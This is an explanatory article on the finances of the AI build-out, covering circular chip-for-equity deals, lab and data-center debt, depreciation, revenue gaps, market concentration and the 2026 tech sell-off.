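No cash has come from outside the three companies, and together they have $5 billion less than they started with. Yet the chipmaker and the cloud provider report combined profits of $13.3 billion. If these two are publicly traded and the lab is private, most investors see the profits much more clearly than the loss. The chipmaker has in effect exchanged chips that cost $5 billion for shares in the lab. This is a good deal if the lab succeeds, but if the lab fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a source of orders.

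If the lab's customers pay it $8 billion, it needs only $2 billion from the chipmaker to buy the same computing, and most of the revenue from that purchase reflects real demand. The share of a lab's spending that its customers fund is therefore more informative than whether a circular deal exists.

The best-known circular deal shrank before much money had changed hands. In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. New Street Research, an analyst firm, estimated that each $10 billion Nvidia invested would bring Nvidia about $35 billion in chip purchases or lease payments, so OpenAI would have had to find most of that money elsewhere. The letter was not a binding contract, so it guaranteed neither the funding for OpenAI nor the orders for Nvidia. In February 2026 Nvidia agreed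 to invest $30 billion as part of a larger funding round. The next month its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the full $100 billion was unlikely.

Companies that invest in the labs can also report higher profits when the value of their stakes rises. Fred Hickey, who writes an investment newsletter, said in July 2026 that about 40% of the growth in S&P 500 earnings in the first quarter came from companies marking up their stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to the podcast digest Pod Street Week (2026). Without those gains, he said, earnings growth was 16%. A company can report such a gain without selling any shares or receiving cash, and it has to report a loss if the lab's value falls.

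### Sensible investment or another Lucent

Defenders of these deals argue that Nvidia is helping customers meet demand that already exists. Zlatev said that investors can now track demand almost in real time by counting tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. Investors had much less information in 1999. Rising rents support the view that the demand exists, because customers do not normally bid up the price of something they have too much of. A supplier with plenty of cash may reasonably fund a promising customer that banks consider too new, especially if the chips can be rented to someone else if the customer fails.

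Critics compare Nvidia with Lucent and Nortel, which lent young phone companies money to buy telecom equipment. The loans increased sales during the boom, but when the phone companies failed, the suppliers lost both the loans and future orders. Lucent, for example, had helped finance Winstar, a wireless company that went bankrupt in April 2001.

Nvidia's investment in OpenAI differs from Lucent's loans to its customers because OpenAI does not have to repay it. A young company funded by shareholders can survive a bad year more easily than one with loans coming due. But according to Pod Street Week's summary of his remarks, Chanos argued in July 2026 that Nvidia's investments also help the recipients raise more debt and equity from others. Lenders may take Nvidia's involvement as a sign of quality, and the customer may then owe far more than Nvidia invested. Neoclouds borrow heavily, so they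 resemble Lucent's customers more closely than the labs do.

### AI debt in late 2026

Oracle has become the clearest test of how much lenders trust the labs. By July 2026, S&P had cut its credit rating to one notch above junk and named OpenAI as the reason, according to Ed Zitron, a strong critic of the AI industry. Oracle's contract with OpenAI is worth $300 billion over five years, but Zitron cited an estimate that the capacity Oracle is building to fulfill it will cost $340 billion to more than $400 billion. If that is right, Oracle can only recover the cost if OpenAI renews or other customers take its place. Oracle also warned in its annual report that OpenAI might not pay.

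Some funds are allowed to hold only investment-grade debt, so one more downgrade would force them to sell Oracle's bonds. Lenders had already shown some caution. Powerloom's *The First Fissures*, a newsletter article, cited reports that banks had trouble with pricing when they tried to resell $38 billion of debt for an Oracle campus. Oracle then announced plans to raise $50 billion through shares and bonds.

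The neoclouds' position is more mixed. CoreWeave lost $740 million in the first quarter of 2026 but had a $99.4 billion backlog of orders, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Legendary Short Seller Jim Chanos Issues Dire Prediction* (2026). Chanos regards it as an equipment-leasing business. He said in June that such companies were earning only about 5–8% a year on their capital before tax, even during a shortage. A company that pays a similar rate on its debt has almost nothing left for shareholders, however many orders it has. Neoclouds can still borrow, though. In August 2026, Nebius sold convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares, at interest rates of 0.5% and 4.5%.

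In July, Chanos also objected to when depreciation starts. Companies record chips they have bought but not yet used as "construction in progress", along with some of the project's interest and labor costs. They don't depreciate the chips until they start using them. Wallstreetcn (2026), a Chinese financial news site, reported his example of chips that sit unused for 18 months. A five- or six-year schedule then ends six and a half or seven and a half years after the purchase. This is ordinary accounting, since an unused machine does not wear out, but a GPU can become outdated in a warehouse. When large amounts of equipment start to depreciate at once, this will put pressure on profits.

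Chanos himself assumes in his models that chips last ten years, which favors the builders by lowering the yearly cost, and he still finds most data centers unprofitable. He objects to building a 20-year asset on the strength of a rental contract that lasts one or two years. In July he said such a contract might return 20–25%, well above the single-digit returns he had given for neoclouds a month earlier. With either return, the owner has no assurance about rents after the contract ends.

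Chanos also tracks the hyperscalers' return on incremental invested capital, the extra profit they earn on each extra dollar invested. He said it had fallen from about 40% to 20% in 18 months and could reach 10% if spending continued at the same pace. Construction in progress lowers this return because the money counts as invested before the equipment can earn anything, so some of the fall may reverse as data centers open. Chanos expects managers to slow spending if the return falls below 10%, which would hurt the neoclouds that depend on their orders. Amazon's and Alphabet's plans for 2027 show no sign of a slowdown yet.

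## AI revenue, stock-market concentration and the case for the spending

The returns that Chanos tracks will recover only if customers pay far more for AI than they did in 2025. In his November 2025 interview, Kedrosky considered whether that money might come from payments by every iPhone user, a share of the world's wage bill or sales to software developers.

The same month, JPMorgan's analysts calculated that AI would need about $650 billion of revenue a year, indefinitely, to earn a 10% return on the investment they expected through 2030. That came to $34.72 a month from every iPhone user. The table applies JPMorgan's target to each of Kedrosky's groups, using rough figures for the size of the last two.

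| Who pays | Size of the group | Payment that yields $650 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone users | 1.56 billion people | $34.72 a month each |
| Employers | about $60 trillion in wages | 1.1% of the wage bill |
| Software developers | 30–47 million people | $14,000–22,000 a year each |

The iPhone and wage figures describe the same sum. The iPhone figure sounds absurd because most people use AI for free, while the wage figure sounds modest because an employer could afford 1.1% if AI made workers even slightly more productive. Developers could not easily pay all of it. Even $14,000 is about a tenth of the median American developer's pay, and most developers elsewhere earn much less.

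JPMorgan's target may also be too low. David George, who runs the growth fund at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, put the cost of the build-out at $5 trillion over five to seven years in Odd Lots' *A16Z's David George on How Private and Public Markets Fused Into One* (2026). If everything were in place at once, with half the money spent on equipment that lasts six years and half on buildings that last indefinitely, a 10% return would take about $574 billion a year from the equipment and $250 billion from the buildings. The total would be about $824 billion a year, excluding the cost of electricity and staff.

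However, some of the return on the spending will never appear as AI revenue. Meta sells very little AI directly, but it uses the technology to choose posts and target advertisements, and its revenue rose 26% in the third quarter of 2026.

### What customers pay the labs

OpenAI said its annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, and by March 2026 it was taking in about $2 billion a month. Anthropic grew faster. Its annualized revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion in February and more than $30 billion in April. (Annualized revenue is usually the latest month's sales multiplied by 12, so it runs ahead of what a fast-growing company has earned over the past year.)

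The two labs together were therefore collecting about $54 billion a year by spring, or 8% of JPMorgan's target. If that doubled every year, it would reach $650 billion in late 2029. This is much better than the doubters of 2025 expected, but the telecom builders went wrong by assuming that a growth rate would continue.

The rapid growth of Azure and Google's cloud division also supports the optimists. But adding those sales to the labs' revenue would count some money twice. If a customer pays a lab $100 and the lab spends $70 of it on computing, the two companies together report $170 of revenue, although only $100 came from the customer. The $650 billion has to come from customers like that one, or from gains such as Meta's.

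### Costs that rise with use

Kedrosky objected to the labs' unit economics because their costs rise with use. A traditional software company spends heavily to write a program but almost nothing to serve one more customer, while a lab needs chips and electricity for every answer.

Flat subscriptions make this worse. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and each request costs the lab one cent, the lab has $15 left for its other expenses after 500 requests but loses $30 after 5,000. Blodget said in Odd Lots' *Henry Blodget on the Software Selloff Hysteria and the Problem for OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI was losing money on its heaviest users. Alloway made a similar point two days later when she asked van Geelen how AI would make money "as it sort of eats the world".

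A lab can fix the subscription problem by limiting use or charging for each request. George expects many business customers to pay for results instead, such as each customer complaint the software resolves. A lab could then profit from heavy use, unless competitors force the price down to the cost of computing.

Cheaper Chinese models are one source of that pressure, and Kedrosky and Alloway discussed whether these models undercut the case for the spending. In Odd Lots' *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026), van Geelen said a model from the Chinese company MiniMax was relatively comparable to Anthropic's and 90% cheaper. A lab that cut its prices by 90% would need ten times as much usage to keep the same revenue.

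So far, use of AI has grown fast enough to offset the fall in its cost. Van Geelen said the cost of having AI do a given piece of mental work had fallen perhaps 10 to 30 times in a year, and the labs' revenue rose steeply over the same period as customers kept finding longer and harder jobs for the models. Cheap models are a bigger threat to the labs than to the owners of data centers, because Chinese models need chips too. The owners would suffer if customers ran out of new uses, and it is hard to predict when that might happen.

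### The case for the build-out

Van Geelen had made the optimistic case in October 2025, after visiting OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, one of five sites in a half-trillion-dollar plan. In Odd Lots' *James Van Geelen on the Next Phase of the AI Buildout* (2025), he described 7,000 workers and a site comparable in area to lower Manhattan. The developers were installing ten 35-megawatt gas turbines because they did not trust the Texas grid. They had chosen a simple, less efficient type because advanced turbines had a wait of several years. Such shortages raise costs, but they also limit how quickly the industry can overbuild.

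His main argument was that customers used all the new capacity as soon as it opened, whereas the telecom companies had left much of their fiber unused. He still saw signs of a bubble in the complicated financing, especially the off-balance-sheet vehicles that borrowed against GPUs, and in talk of building a "Machine God". He thought Nvidia had good reason to finance its customers, because it would gain most from rapid progress, and a halt in spending would be catastrophic for it.

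George went further in February 2026 and said there were "no dark GPUs". Chips two generations old had held their rental price, and Google was still using ten-year-old AI chips. More than a billion people used AI, and active users spent about 30 minutes a day on it. He called this the strongest demand he had seen in his career. His firm owns a stake in OpenAI and has invested in companies that earn about two-thirds of all private AI revenue, so he has unusually good information and a lot to gain if others agree with him.

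Rented chips can still sit unused, though. Anjney Midha, founder of the computing company AMP, said in Odd Lots' *Anjney Midha's Plan to Radically Lower the Price of Compute* (2026) that most labs waste 30–50% of their capacity. They sign long leases for enough chips to cover their busiest hours, then leave some idle the rest of the time. Midha believes better software could raise utilization from 60% to more than 95%. At a rent of $2.50 an hour, that would cut the cost of each useful hour from $4.17 to $2.63.

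Raising utilization from 60% to 95% would give the labs 58% more computing from the same chips. That would improve their unit economics, but it might not help the companies they lease from, because the labs could put off leasing more unless demand grew by as much. Full leases are therefore weaker evidence of demand than van Geelen and George suggested, and the rising rents that Zlatev cited are better evidence.

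George also argued that nobody has to commit the whole $5 trillion now. Companies can watch demand and adjust their plans in about 12 months, whereas the telecom builders had to lay their networks before they knew who would use them. This flexibility should limit how much a hyperscaler loses. But if every hyperscaler cuts its orders in the same year, chipmakers and neoclouds will face the abrupt stop that Chanos warned about. Leases and debts would also remain after the plans changed.

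### When AI's success became the worry

Shares in software companies fell sharply early in 2026 because investors began to fear that AI would work too well. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had become good at writing code. Traders called the fall the "SaaSpocalypse", after software as a service (SaaS), the business of selling programs by subscription. The industry's growth had already been slowing, according to the notes to a February episode of Odd Lots with the software investor Jared Sleeper. Investors worried that many of the companies would eventually be worth nothing and were earning little in the meantime.

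George thought the established companies would keep most of their customers but struggle to grow, because nearly all new corporate software budgets were going to AI. He predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would add more revenue in 2026 than the rest of the software industry combined. Anthropic's annualized revenue alone rose by more than $20 billion between December and April, so the prediction looks reasonable.

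On 22 February, Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", which van Geelen co-wrote. It imagines a future in which AI infrastructure shares push the S&P 500 to 8,000. In this scenario, companies then replace white-collar workers faster than the economy can create other jobs for them, unemployment passes 10% and the stock market falls by about 40%.

In this scenario, AI could cause a financial crisis through losses to lenders, even if every data center was full. Private credit funds had lent to software companies on the assumption that customers would keep renewing their subscriptions, which they might not do if AI offered a substitute. The workers most exposed to AI also tend to have excellent credit scores, so lenders rarely expect them to default.

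Van Geelen put the scenario's probability at perhaps 10–15% and said his base case was closer to his critics' view. He expected the disruption to take five to 15 years instead of three. Shares still fell the next day, and economists and banks spent the week responding. The trading firm Citadel Securities argued that AI's ability to improve itself would not make companies adopt it any faster. Van Geelen replied that people might not need to adopt anything, because software companies can add AI to programs already in use, as they once did with spellcheck. The hosts asked whether a government collecting taxes from an AI boom could support the people who lost their jobs. He agreed that it could, but thought it should plan for this beforehand.

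Traders on a prediction market soon put the odds at 11.6%, close to van Geelen's estimate, but this gives that estimate little support. They had staked only about $125,000, and the contract would pay out if any three of five events occurred, including a 30% fall in the S&P 500, a 10% fall in house prices and unemployment above 10%. A financial crash unrelated to AI could cause all three.

Blodget, speaking at the live Odd Lots recording on 25 February, described the software panic as hysteria. A company that runs on a program needs a supplier who will take responsibility when the program fails, and a junior employee with an AI agent cannot offer that. He noted that about 90% of workers would still have jobs even in the doom scenario. He was more worried about OpenAI, whose valuation had risen from $300 billion to $800 billion in less than a year. Its supporters expected it to dominate AI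 as Google had dominated search, but Google's model, Gemini, had caught up in less than two years.

### Why investors can lose when AI succeeds

OpenAI's valuation rose faster than its sales. The $300 billion valuation was 25 times expected annual revenue, while the $800 billion valuation was about 33 times the annualized revenue of March 2026. If revenue then quadrupled to $100 billion, OpenAI kept a fifth of it as profit, and shareholders valued the company at 25 times that profit, it would be worth $500 billion. Anyone who had bought at $800 billion would have lost more than a third of their money, even though revenue had quadrupled.

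How much profit a lab can keep depends largely on how easily its customers can leave. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, thinks they can leave very easily. In the November 2026 conversation with Krugman, he said that a user who complains to Claude about the cost will get instructions for moving to ChatGPT. He also thinks older models are good enough for most purposes, just as most drivers don't need a car that goes 1,000 miles an hour. Krugman added that the big spenders of the dot-com era received little of the money eventually made from the internet.

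Furman is still reluctant to call AI a bubble, partly because he called Tesla one in April 2017 and its shares have since risen by about 2,000%. He also pointed out that a small chance of an enormous success can justify a high price. A 5% chance of owning a company worth $20 trillion is worth $1 trillion on average. This is a fair defense of buying shares in a lab but a poor defense of lending to one, since a lender gets back only the loan and the interest however well the lab does.

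### Market concentration and household wealth

Most Americans who own AI shares hold them through index funds and never chose them individually. JPMorgan estimated in October 2025 that 30 AI-linked companies made up 44% of the S&P 500's value. A month earlier, Michael Cembalest, a strategist at the bank, calculated that AI-related companies had accounted for about 80% of the index's earnings growth since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

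A year later the index depended on AI almost as heavily for its growth. Rijo (2026) reported in *AI to supply 75% of S&P 500 earnings growth next year, Barclays* that Barclays expected AI to supply 75% of the growth in S&P 500 earnings in 2027. If earnings grew by 16%, only four percentage points would come from everything else. Rijo also described the market as being in denial, which seems too strong given the report's own figure that 60% of the investors Barclays surveyed saw AI financing as a problem.

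The S&P 500 also left out the largest labs because they were private. After the George interview, the hosts observed that listed technology companies look reasonably priced partly because they make so much money. An index that included the big private companies would look more expensive. One of those labs, Anthropic, went public in November 2026, and its seven co-founders were each worth more than $20 billion afterward, according to Bloomberg News' *Big Take*.

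When share prices fall, households feel poorer and spend less. JPMorgan estimated in October 2025 that AI-linked shares had added more than $5 trillion to American household wealth in a year, and that people were spending about $180 billion more as a result, or 3.6 cents for each dollar gained. Gita Gopinath estimated in *The Economist* that month that a fall on the scale of the dot-com crash would destroy $20 trillion of household wealth and reduce growth in consumer spending by 3.5 percentage points, which is also between three and four cents per dollar lost.

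The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of household-owned shares, so they would take most of the loss if AI shares fell. Other households would be hurt mainly through their jobs, if the wealthy cut back on restaurants, travel and home improvements. That drop in spending would affect the whole economy even if no loans defaulted. Alloway's comparison with housing is stronger for this effect on spending than for lending, because a fall in AI shares could cause a downturn as well as result from one.

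### The autumn 2026 sell-off

On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Investors worried about financing and the returns on AI spending, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). They also feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction. The PHLX index of chip shares fell further, losing a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

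Nvidia announced during the sell-off that its quarterly revenue had doubled. The sell-off therefore reflected doubts about later years or about share prices, not a shortage of orders. It was also far smaller than the crash Gopinath had in mind. If households cut spending by 3.6 cents for each dollar of wealth they lose, a $5 trillion loss would reduce consumer spending by less than 1%.

Krugman, Furman and Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, recorded their conversation a week after the November fall. Bernstein was the most inclined of the three to call AI a bubble. He and his colleague Ryan Cummings had compared the planned spending with plausible earnings in 2025 and found a large gap, and he had since become more worried because companies were borrowing much more. He had sold part of his holdings in the sector.

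Krugman doubted that AI is a bubble partly because the public doesn't seem excited about it. He remembered bars showing financial news in the late 1990s and television programs about flipping houses in the 2000s, and he sees nothing like that now. Established companies are doing most of the spending. But even people with no opinion about AI now have a large stake in it if they own a broad stock fund. Furman keeps all his financial assets in a fund that aims to own every listed company in the world, and he joked that this implies he doesn't think AI is a bubble.
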